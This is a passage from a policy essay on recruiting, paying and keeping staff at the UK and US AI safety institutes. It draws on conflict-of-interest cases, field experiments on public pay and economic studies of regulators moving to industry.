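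Within weeks, the centre also had to deal with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fall held talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report that the Financial Express cites. When the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", Mitchell reports in *SCOOP*. With Burns in charge, the company's critics would have dismissed that endorsement, even if he had stayed out of the tests.

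The political reading starts with the timing. Burns's years at Anthropic were no secret, and a department worried about a conflict would normally agree terms for recusal and the sale of any shares before appointing someone. In this case the White House reportedly stepped in when it learned the name of the company. It reportedly objected to Anthropic, although Burns had also worked at OpenAI, whose models the centre tests too.

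By then the administration was openly at odds with Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Khanna wrote that "many believe" Burns lost the job because of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Khanna opposes the administration, and his letter presents this as a common belief, not as something he can prove. The hostility also wasn't universal, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time.

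The same administration's treatment of other people is better evidence. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ethics waivers that let him work on policy while keeping some technology investments. Its Tech Force scheme invites companies including OpenAI to lend managers, who keep their shares. If it had applied one standard to everyone, the administration would have had to turn some of these people away or offer Burns similar terms.

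Politics therefore explains the decision better than Burns's conflict of interest does, though the conflict was real. This would be easier to judge if the Commerce Department said whether it had discussed recusal with him and whether it would have rejected a researcher who came straight from another developer.

If politics did decide it, the case also shows a gap in rules that cover only industry. A director whom the White House can remove in four days may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses it. The heads of audit offices have stronger protection. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term and can be dismissed only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves for 15 years. UK AISI and the US centre are units inside government departments, and their directors have no such guarantee.

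### Matt Clifford

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, advised two British prime ministers on AI and wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it connected to AI. ARIA doesn't test models or oversee developers, but its chair helps direct research money and learns about promising work before competitors do.

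Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told Parliament in a letter that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed safeguards with the department's top civil servant. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company would get no advantage from what he learned at ARIA.

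On 2 September, Anthropic announced that it had appointed ARIA's chair as its managing director of international affairs. He would lead the company's dealings with governments outside North America and remain ARIA's chair. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She described his new job as a global lobbying role and asked whether any conflict would ever be too serious to manage through recusal.

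On 6 September Clifford decided to step down, and he announced it the next day, saying he didn't want the new role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026) observes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the facts fit both accounts.

McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November for the handover. During that time, ARIA couldn't agree any partnership with Anthropic, Clifford couldn't use his position to support the company's fundraising or public profile, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. It is odd that two months as a temporary chair came with stricter terms than the original open-ended arrangement. McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards, but he also asked officials to consider strengthening how the department handles conflicts. In his letter, he didn't directly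 answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal.

The August safeguards might have worked, but nobody had time to find out, and people who put independence first see that as the point of the case. Officials had examined the conflict privately and approved the arrangement, but it lasted only days once outsiders knew about it. Recusal was a particularly weak safeguard here because so much of ARIA's work involves AI. The chair would have missed many important decisions if he had left the room whenever one might favour Anthropic, and judging each case himself would have meant repeatedly explaining why he stayed.

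Critics also objected to Clifford's inside knowledge of government AI policy. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that taking such knowledge to a company soon after leaving government gives the company a huge advantage, Dnews reported. Clifford had left Downing Street only about a year earlier. His move wasn't unusual, since Rishi Sunak has taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne has joined OpenAI.

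### Who would be left to hire

An obvious objection to strict rules is that they exclude most of the people worth hiring. A ban on anyone who had worked for a frontier developer would have kept Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung out of UK AISI and Paul Christiano out of the US institute. Scrutiny bodies could still recruit from the more than a third of new American and Canadian AI PhDs who stay outside industry, but few of them will have trained a frontier model. Without that experience, a body could publish honest results that were wrong, and outsiders might trust them because the staff had no conflicts of interest.

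In 2007 Congress told the FDA to reduce, each year for five years, the share of experts on its advisory committees who served despite a conflict of interest. The agency had trouble filling seats, and Congress dropped the limit in 2012. Frontier AI has far fewer independent specialists than medicine, so a similar limit would probably cause shortages sooner.

Supporters of independence can answer that examiners don't have to know everything. They can question developers' staff as witnesses, in public where possible, and leave the decision to their own staff, who have no stake in it. This works well for learning how a training run is organised, but less well when a witness leaves something out, because the examiner needs some of the same experience to ask about it.

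People without shares can also be biased. A researcher who resigned from a developer in protest, as Coxon did, has nothing to gain from its valuation but may be ready to believe the worst about it. A university scientist may depend on a developer for computing power or research grants. Conflict-of-interest rules work best for financial stakes because those stakes are easy to measure.

The rules also differ in how many recruits they deter. A one-year recusal from a former employer's models is a small loss to a team that tests several companies, provided the recruit has sold any shares. The government could make selling easier by asking developers, in their access agreements, to buy back a recruit's vested shares at the price of the last tender offer. A developer that refused would find it harder to complain that public examiners lacked experience.

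Cooling-off periods deter researchers who want a few years in government before returning to industry, the group public bodies currently find easiest to attract. A year without pay would be hard to afford on a public salary, and a researcher's skills would go out of date during it. Paying people while they wait would help. If 25 researchers left UK AISI each year, giving them six months' pay at an average of £105,000 a year would cost about £1.3 million before tax and pensions. That is roughly 2% of the institute's regular budget, and the true cost would be lower because some leavers would go to universities or other parts of government.

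## Does pay decide who joins and who stays?

Paying researchers through a cooling-off period makes sense only if money affects whether they take public jobs. The four views differ on how much it does, and each has implications for who leaves as well as who joins.

If mission and access matter most, we would expect a modest raise to attract few extra recruits, and staff to leave when the work gets worse or they find a better way to serve the same cause. If pay matters most, we would expect public bodies to recruit mainly early-career researchers and lose them to developers once the pay gap becomes large. Supporters of borrowing researchers from developers expect short stays at any salary, because they think researchers need to return to keep up. People who put independence first can accept some of those losses, and would worry more about governments pushing good people out.

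### Experiments with public pay

To study who takes public jobs, several economists have advertised the same post in different places and randomly chosen the terms offered in each. Any large difference between the applicants should therefore come from the terms.

In 2011 a Mexican federal programme wanted to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. For *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi randomly set the monthly wage at 3,750 or 5,000 pesos at each of 106 recruitment sites. Applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. The higher wage attracted people who did better on the intelligence test and had earned more in their previous jobs, and they were at least as motivated as the others. About 43% of job offers were accepted at the lower wage and 58% at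 the higher one. The economists estimated that each 1% rise in the wage would bring in about 2% more recruits. Candidates were less willing to take a post far from home, but the higher wage partly offset this.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of advertising career prospects, rather than changing salary, in a national drive to recruit community health workers across 48 districts of Zambia. Posters stressed the chance of promotion in half of the districts and service to the community in the other half. About 2,500 people applied and roughly 300 started work. The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the difference was confined to the weaker applicants, whom the selection panels mostly turned down. The people hired in those districts were more able than the other recruits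 and just as public-spirited. They made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas was 25% lower.

Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) reports a less reassuring result from Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting health promoters in roughly 300 villages. Part of their income would come from selling health products, so nobody knew what they would earn. Depending on the village, recruiters quoted the lowest, average or highest likely earnings, although the real terms were the same everywhere. Quoting higher earnings brought in more applicants and filled more posts. But it also made villagers think the job would do less for the community, and the most public-spirited people became less likely to apply. Those people did the job better and stayed in it longer.

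The studies suggest that higher pay sometimes attracts less motivated people. The Ugandan job was new, so villagers used the earnings to guess what kind of work it was. In Zambia, the panels had about eight applicants for every place and could pick people who were both able and public-spirited. An employer that is little known or has few applicants has more reason to worry that a high salary will put off the people it wants.

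Raising the pay of existing staff may not improve their work. Indonesia doubled the base pay of teachers who gained a professional certificate, and Joppe de Ree, Karthik Muralidharan, Menno Pradhan and colleagues (2018) brought the raise forward for eligible teachers in 120 of 360 schools. *Double for Nothing?* found that those teachers were happier with their income and less likely to have a second job, but their pupils learned no more than pupils in the other schools. Likewise, a government that raised every UK AISI researcher's pay should not expect better tests just because the testers earned more. The raise would have to improve the tests by changing who joins or how long they stay.

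### What carries over to AI researchers

None of these jobs competed with an offer of a million pounds in shares. In Mexico, even the lower wage was more than most people in the surrounding areas earned, so the study compared a good offer with a better one. Many of UK AISI's candidates could earn more in industry, and most of them still could if UK AISI raised its pay by a third, the difference between the two Mexican wages.

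Suppose a researcher takes a public job if its salary, plus the amount they would give up to do the work, at least matches their best industry offer. A graduate with an offer of £120,000 who would give up £30,000 will refuse £75,000 but accept £90,000, so a £15,000 raise is enough to recruit them. A senior researcher might have an offer of £1.2 million and be willing to give up £500,000, but would still refuse anything under £700,000. Raising the institute's top salary from £145,000 to £200,000 would not recruit that person, and it would not change the decision of a colleague who already accepts £145,000. On these assumptions, a modest raise does the most to recruit junior researchers, whom public bodies already find easiest to attract.

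People may also be willing to give up less pay as they get older. The experiments in Mexico and Zambia mostly tested who applies and who accepts, so they provide little evidence on this problem.

These studies' findings on motivation apply to frontier AI better than their numbers do. The field is small, and most serious candidates for UK AISI can ask someone who has worked there what the job is like, so they would infer less about it from a higher salary than villagers in Uganda did. For junior posts, the institute can also choose among many applicants, as the Zambian panels did. It has less choice when hiring a research director, since only a few dozen people may be qualified and some would have to move from California. The Mexican result on distance suggests that higher pay would make them more likely to move, though perhaps not by much if they have a family.

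### Who has left UK AISI

Geoffrey Irving has explained both why he joined the institute and why he left. When he moved there from Google DeepMind, he argued in *Why I joined AISI*, a piece for technical people considering a similar move, that coordination on AI was important and that too few people were working on it. He started in April 2024, became chief scientist and announced his departure two years later.

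In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls the institute his favourite job so far and writes that his reasons for joining still apply. He gives family reasons for returning to the San Francisco Bay Area and doesn't mention pay. He thinks working inside the government has become easier in many ways, because a team that gets results earns more freedom. He says he will stay on as an adviser, and he invites experienced research directors to take over his job.

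If this is the full story, a higher salary would probably not have kept Irving, but the San Francisco office that the institute once planned might have. His case also shows that people can leave while still believing in the mission, so a body that recruits well on its mission can't assume that the mission will also keep people.

Irving next co-founded a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent Research and is now called Resolution. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Two of his co-founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from UK AISI's alignment team, which had run the £30 million Alignment Project. More researchers from that team were due to follow. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research nonprofit.

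Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and aims to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million (£75 million to £113 million). Even the lower figure is more than UK AISI's regular annual budget. Much of the money would go on computing, because the founders want AI systems to do a large part of the research. But a nonprofit on that scale could still pay well above civil service rates, so the move doesn't prove the researchers were indifferent to money.

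The founders give two reasons for not joining a developer, neither of them about salary. They expect to find obstacles as well as solutions, and think it is "easier to be loud from the outside". They also think safety research at the large companies has narrowed to too few ideas. The first reason may also discourage people from joining a government department, because civil servants can't easily campaign in public if they believe ministers are ignoring a danger.

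Alignment theory is probably the part of UK AISI's work that least needs to be done inside government. Researchers can work on proofs anywhere, but testing for weapons knowledge requires government secrets and unreleased models. Losing the alignment researchers therefore hurts the institute's role as a verifier less than losing the same number of people from its cyber team would. Irving's departure is more serious because, by the end, he was spending about 80% of his time giving broad advice to most of the research teams, and a specialist in one subject couldn't easily replace him.

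Resolution also plans to hire experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to train people who need much mentoring. Its founders accept that they may be adding to a shortage of senior people. Irving recommends UK AISI to early-career researchers as a place where senior scientists will mentor them. The institute could end up training people for nonprofits as well as for developers, which would help the field but leave the institute with the expense.

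Some other departures from the British and American bodies are also public:

| Person | Public post | Next main work |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK AISI | Resolution |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Alignment team, UK AISI | Resolution |
| Jacob Pfau | Alignment team, UK AISI | Resolution |
| Yarin Gal | Research director, UK AISI | University of Oxford, where he had kept his post |
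| Tomek Korbak | Researcher, UK AISI | OpenAI, which later fired him |
| Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse | Communications officer, UK AISI | Independent writing |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Head of safety, US AI Safety Institute and its successor | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit |

Two of the eight went to developers and four went to nonprofits, which fits the mission view better than the market-pay view. But the table lists people whom journalists write about or who publicly announce their own departures. An engineer who spends two years at UK AISI and then takes a job at Google DeepMind may only update a LinkedIn profile. Advocates of market pay predict quiet departures like this, and the table would miss nearly all of them.

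Jade Leung isn't on the list because she stayed in government. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office. UK AISI has lost a full-time technology officer, but the government has kept most of her expertise.

Hastings-Woodhouse didn't have a technical job, but her reason for leaving is unusually clear. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that she became independent after a year as the institute's digital communications officer so that she could speak her mind. The Civil Service Code would have made that difficult while she worked there. People who join because they think AI is very dangerous are likely to want to talk about it publicly, and a raise doesn't remove the Code's restrictions.

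UK AISI doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate. Turnover among the SEC's professional staff reached 15% in 2000. At that rate, a team of 100 researchers would lose 15 people a year, and at the SEC's later rate of just under 10%, it would lose about nine. A few known departures are therefore consistent with either low or high turnover. The 2026 departures stand out because several people left one small team together and the chief scientist went with them.

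### Sick leave and release dates

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several UK AISI employees had taken sick leave because of stress. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed the stress on tight schedules for testing unreleased models and on anxiety about how quickly AI was improving and spreading. Morale had suffered as a result. One former employee thought that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can produce a stressful and sometimes toxic culture, including among managers.

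Babel's Ukrainian summary of the same *FT* article adds that the employees on leave were receiving psychological help. A former employee told the newspaper that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially alarmed by the latest jump in what AI can do, including its ability to create viruses unlike any in nature. These specialists' work would be the hardest for a developer to dismiss or a government to replace.

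"Several" could mean three people or ten, a big difference in a body of over 100. Surveys by Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggest that 2% to 3% of workers suffer from work-related stress, depression or anxiety in a given year, so an ordinary employer of UK AISI's size would expect two or three cases, not all of which would lead to time off. The report suggests a higher rate, but four anonymous sources can't establish how much higher.

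The complaint about schedules is easier to believe because the institute depends on developers for access. Developers decide when to release their models, and testers who need two more weeks usually can't get them. When several developers release models close together, the same few specialists may have to test all of them.

Higher salaries wouldn't give those specialists more time. Extra colleagues might, once they had learned the work. Longer access to models before release might too, and it would cost the government nothing, but developers would have to agree to it. Hiring more researchers at existing pay levels would probably help exhausted staff more than raises would.

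The Financial Times found similar distress at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where employees have complained publicly and some leading researchers have resigned. These companies pay several times what UK AISI does, so high pay evidently doesn't prevent burnout. It may make people put up with burnout for longer, but it also gives them the savings to leave.

The former employee's comment complicates the mission view. The belief that the work matters more than anything else attracts many recruits, but it can also make them feel unable to take a weekend off. A body that recruits this way may lose its most dedicated people first unless it protects its staff from overwork, for example by limiting how many urgent tests anyone does in a row.

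### Researchers who turned developers down

The best evidence for the mission view comes from people who refused better-paid jobs. The New York Times reported that some UK AISI staff did so. In a well-publicised case elsewhere in September 2026, Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR and wrote that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. DNA India (2026) reports that he had enjoyed his job at DeepMind but left because he had come to think the risk from superintelligent AI was very high, with serious harm a real possibility within five years.

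Engels almost certainly gave up a lot of money to join METR, but METR isn't a public body, and its lowest advertised salary is about 30% higher than UK AISI's highest. His choice shows that a researcher will give up developers' shares for work he believes in, but not that Engels would also have given up half or more of a METR salary to join the civil service.

Bilal Chughtai resigned from the same DeepMind team within weeks of Engels, also because of the dangers of AI. He planned to help more people work on reducing them. Neither he nor Engels joined a government body. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit a pattern in the table above. Many of the researchers who care most about safety now have a third option besides a developer or the state, one that pays better than the state and puts fewer limits on what they may say.

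A government that wants people like Engels has to compete on pay with METR, Apollo Research and perhaps Resolution, but it doesn't have to match OpenAI's share awards. Matching Apollo's advertised salaries would take a raise of tens of thousands of pounds for most posts, far less than the £200,000 each needed to match a developer's salary. The raise would also be aimed at people who have already decided that they don't want to work for a developer.

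### Losing leaders in Washington

America's CAISI has lost its leaders faster than UK AISI, although their pay ceilings are nearly the same. Industry pays more in the United States, so the American ceiling is probably a bigger handicap, but that gap in industry pay hardly explains what happened in 2026.

In April the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, its first choice of director, within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned after about three months. The department confirmed his departure on 20 July (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of NIST, the unit's parent body, has been acting director in addition to his main job.

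Fall's reasons aren't clear. He knew the salary when he accepted the job, so pay is unlikely to be why he left three months later, unless somebody made him a much better offer. The job itself may have been difficult. Around the time Fall started, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited two White House officials to co-manage the unit: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A director with a department, a parent institute and two White House officials above him would have had little room to make his own decisions.

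The White House then moved to take more direct control. In October it planned to bring three of the unit's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA, citing The Information. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the unit's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI. By November, former officials were telling the Associated Press that the unit's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

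The three senior people would stay in government, but the unit would lose them from a small staff, and the remaining researchers might reasonably wonder who would defend an unwelcome result. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and possibly more money, ABC News reports. If so, the move might help recruitment, though it would appeal more to people who want influence over policy than to those who want independence.

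The unit also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The reason may be politics, the lack of a permanent director to approve reports, or a shortage of people to write them. The halt removes one thing a public body can offer researchers instead of money. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and someone who spent two years on results that nobody outside the unit could read would have little to show the next employer.

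Workload probably matters too. Congress gave the unit up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and the administration has asked developers to submit new models to the government for voluntary review. In June a House committee unanimously backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought even that was too little for the unit's work and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the unit could hire.

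If each employee cost $400,000 in pay and overheads, $20 million would cover 50 people and $100 million would cover 250, before any spending on computers. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, since an authorisation only sets out what it may spend. More staff would ease the researchers' workload, but wouldn't have kept Burns in his job or given Fall more authority.

Political instability put the jobs of ordinary staff as well as directors at risk. In February 2025, the month Elizabeth Kelly left, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Nearly everyone at a new body is a recent recruit, with the weakest job protection. Candidates who remember those reports may want a higher salary to make up for the risk, so political instability also makes public pay less competitive.

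Paul Christiano was the unit's head of safety from 2024 to 2026. He now leads the Alignment Research Center and still advises the unit, as Rob Wiblin says in his introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano founded the center before he joined the government, so his return looks more like the end of a temporary stint in public service than a move for higher pay.

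### What leavers don't say

Nobody on record gives pay as the reason for leaving. Politics best explains the turnover among the American unit's directors, but the reasons its researchers left are mostly unknown. In Britain, the reasons on record are family, a wish to speak freely and a different research programme. Workload seems to have caused at least some of the sick leave there.

That is only weak evidence against the market-pay view. People rarely say in a farewell post that they want more money, and a move that someone describes as a family decision may also depend on what the family can afford. Researchers who saw UK AISI's salary and never applied leave no record. At the SEC, however, staff named pay as their main reason for leaving.

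UK AISI could find out at little expense by asking leavers for their reasons in confidence and publishing yearly totals by pay level, including how many went to developers, nonprofits, universities and other parts of government. It could also ask candidates who decline an offer what they accepted instead. If researchers at the top two levels left for developers much more often than those at Level 4, that would be much stronger evidence for raising senior pay than any of these departures. If most of them went to nonprofits, the government would know that it needs to compete with METR more than with OpenAI.

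## Does the prospect of an industry job weaken scrutiny?

Even complete figures on where staff go after leaving UK AISI wouldn't show whether the prospect of those jobs had affected their work. A tester who joins OpenAI may have gone easy on its models, or may have got the job by finding faults that others had missed. Economists have tried to separate these possibilities in fields with better records than AI testing, mainly patents, credit ratings and financial regulation.

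### Two predictions

Under the capture hypothesis, officials go easy on firms they would like to work for, with or without an explicit deal.

The skill hypothesis, which economists also call "schooling" or "human capital", predicts that the prospect of an industry job strengthens scrutiny. If firms hire officials for what they know, an ambitious official has a reason to learn the subject and to be visibly good at catching wrongdoing. But Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, point out that this incentive could also harm the public, because officials might come to favour complicated rules that make their knowledge worth more to a later employer. An AI tester could likewise prefer an evaluation regime so elaborate that companies need former testers to get through it.

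Comparing officials who leave for industry with those who stay can't show whether the prospect of a job weakens scrutiny, because the most able officials probably get the most job offers and would have done better work anyway. It's more useful to compare how the same official treats a future employer and other firms. Researchers also need a later check on whether the decisions were right and, ideally, an event such as a hiring boom that changes the chance of an industry job without changing the official. Otherwise they may mistake honest admiration for a favour, because an official who thinks well of a firm may both judge it kindly and later join it.

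### Favours for future employers

The clearest evidence of capture comes from patents. The US Patent and Trademark Office assigns applications more or less at random within specialist units, so examiners can't choose easy ones from firms they like. Many examiners later join the law firms that file the applications, where they can earn much more. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million applications from late 2001 to 2015 to the examiners' later jobs.

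Patent examiners granted 63% of applications overall, but were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant one from a firm that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, which they might have considered joining too, and this effect was at least half as large. The favoured patents seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

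Two further results make honest admiration for the firms an unlikely explanation. The extra leniency averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in weak years, and there is no obvious reason why examiners would admire firms more during a boom. Examiners also tended to find jobs near their old universities, and those who later left the office granted more patents to firms close to those universities, while those who stayed did not.

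Analysts at credit-rating agencies, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, often move to the companies and banks they deal with. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts who were about to move inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

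*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) tracks 245 Moody's analysts and their 24,406 ratings of securitised products (bundles of loans sold to investors) from 2000 to 2009. Analysts who were optimistic in general were no more likely to get a banking job, but those who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank. ProMarket adds that leavers' ratings of their future employers' securities were as accurate as other analysts' until their last year at Moody's, when their accuracy began to fall. Only about 32 of the analysts (13%) joined a bank whose deals they had rated, so this finding depends on a small group.

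### Leavers often do better work

Kempf's other results support the skill hypothesis. A separate team at Moody's adjusts ratings after they come out, so she could measure how often each analyst was wrong. Major investment banks were 5.5 percentage points more likely to hire an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues doing similar work, a relative increase of 78%.

The prospect of a banking job also seems to have made analysts' ratings more accurate. Kempf looked at swings in banks' demand for staff, and at departures by colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other products. Both changed an analyst's chance of getting a banking job for reasons unrelated to the analyst. A one-standard-deviation rise in that chance improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

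Lawyers at the SEC show a similar pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The SEC settled nearly all its cases, so wins and losses showed little about effort. The researchers instead recorded the damages, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

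SEC lawyers who left for private practice won larger damages in their cases than their colleagues did, and their cases were about as likely to lead to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC were the toughest. Moving from the middle of the range of such specialisation to the top quarter was associated with 28% higher damages, and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. These firms presumably wanted people who knew how to build a strong case. But lawyers bound for the specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or if their new firm already employed many SEC alumni, perhaps because influence mattered more in those jobs.

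The evidence on bank regulators is more indirect. Lucca and colleagues collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector in the states and periods with the most severe enforcement actions, such as withdrawing a bank's deposit insurance. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, the opposite should have happened. But the data don't show whether the strict regulators were the ones who left. Banks in trouble have good reason to hire anyone who understands regulators. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve".

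Most of these findings are compatible. Officials who leave usually do work at least as good as their colleagues' overall, but researchers find favours when they look at how those officials treated the firm that hired them. In the patent data, examiners who later left granted patents that attracted 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' did, except when the applicant was a future or likely employer. An official can therefore be better than average at the job and still be unreliable on the few decisions that matter most to the next employer.

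### Decisions nobody records

Studies of formal decisions miss the cases that officials never open. The SEC doesn't release data on companies it investigated but didn't charge, so deHaan and colleagues could see how hard lawyers pressed the cases they brought, but not which cases they dropped. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made the same objection in The New York Times. POGO had found that former SEC staff were in contact with current staff long before any case reached litigation.

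*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) avoids part of this problem by studying officials who are still in their jobs. The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies mainly to federal staff whose basic pay reaches a set threshold. Using federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, the paper finds that salaries clustered just below the threshold at 33 agencies. It estimates that 49% of their staff respond to the prospect of an industry job, giving up about $6,400 a year to avoid the restriction. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and salaries there clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

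They also found that when the rule began to cover the SEC, its lawyers above the threshold increased their enforcement activity. This suggests that the prospect of an unrestricted private job had been holding them back. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that departing SEC lawyers were tougher, unless the two studies measured different parts of the job. A lawyer might start fewer cases to avoid offending potential employers, but press hard on each one to build a courtroom record that would impress a law firm.

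These estimates are rough. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarises a version of the study from six months earlier, gives 13 agencies instead of 33 and 32% of staff instead of 49%. The economists also found that the agencies with clustering issue fewer rules, but these agencies differ from others in many ways, including how closely elected officials supervise them. Kalmenovitz later co-wrote a paper with a more favourable result. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior federal regulators who had moved between government and industry enforced rules more strictly than those who hadn't.

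Another way to look for hidden favours is to track firms that hire former officials. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied American financial firms' hiring of executives with regulatory experience from 2001 to 2015. On the day of the announcement, the firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry, as they might if investors expected special treatment. But in the following quarter the firms borrowed less and their share prices became less volatile. Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators reduced enforcement or fines in the two years before or after the appointment. Because they looked only at public enforcement, they conclude that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant".

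Former officials can also help a company sell to the government. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined 420,153 people in senior posts at 12,869 firms. They found that firms were more likely to win public contracts after appointing someone who had left a federal agency within the previous two years, which the economists attribute more to knowledge than to favours.

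### People who arrive from industry

Officials can also favour an old employer, though the evidence on this is thinner. DeHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between the SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest, but their sample had only 195 lawyer-case pairings. A newer study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee looks at the SEC staff who review company filings. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, professional loyalties extend beyond a reviewer's direct ties and take several years in public service to weaken. Restrictions that last a year or two and cover only direct ties may therefore be too short and too narrow.

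In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research on whether SEC staff moves have weakened enforcement inconclusive. They think a less noticed risk is that agency leaders who come from the industry bring its culture with them. The data on job offers would not show this, because a director who shares the industry's assumptions may not want to return to it.

### Why the results differ

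Much of the variation seems to depend on how much one official decides alone, what stake the future employer has in the decision, and whether anyone checks the work afterwards.

| Officials | How much one person decides | Future employer's stake | Later check | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Almost everything | Files the application | Little | Favours to future employers |
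| Credit analysts | A large part of a rating | Is the company rated, or sells the product | Moody's own review team, rival agencies and actual losses | Accurate overall, with modest favours |
| SEC trial lawyers | How hard to press a case | Defends companies against the SEC | Courts and public records | Tougher, with some exceptions |
| Bank regulators | Little, for formal actions | May be a supervised bank | Formal actions are public | More departures when enforcement is intense |

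Supervisors at the patent office are supposed to review every decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the review as mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and have output targets. A lenient examiner therefore runs little risk. At Moody's, by contrast, the agency's own review team may correct an overly generous rating of a bank's products within a few years, and a reputation for bad ratings would hurt the analyst's chances of being hired at every other bank.

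The prospect of an industry job can weaken scrutiny when the future employer has a stake in the official's decisions, because the official then has a reason to favour it. A patent examiner who rejects a law firm's application, for example, disappoints a potential employer. By contrast, an SEC lawyer who beats one law firm can impress its competitors, so the lawyer loses nothing by being tough.

The table is a simplification, and four occupations are too few to show which condition matters most. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also concludes that effects differ between agencies, so any single result may not apply to a new field.

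### What carries over to AI testing

None of these studies covers AI testing, so everything in this part is inference from other occupations.

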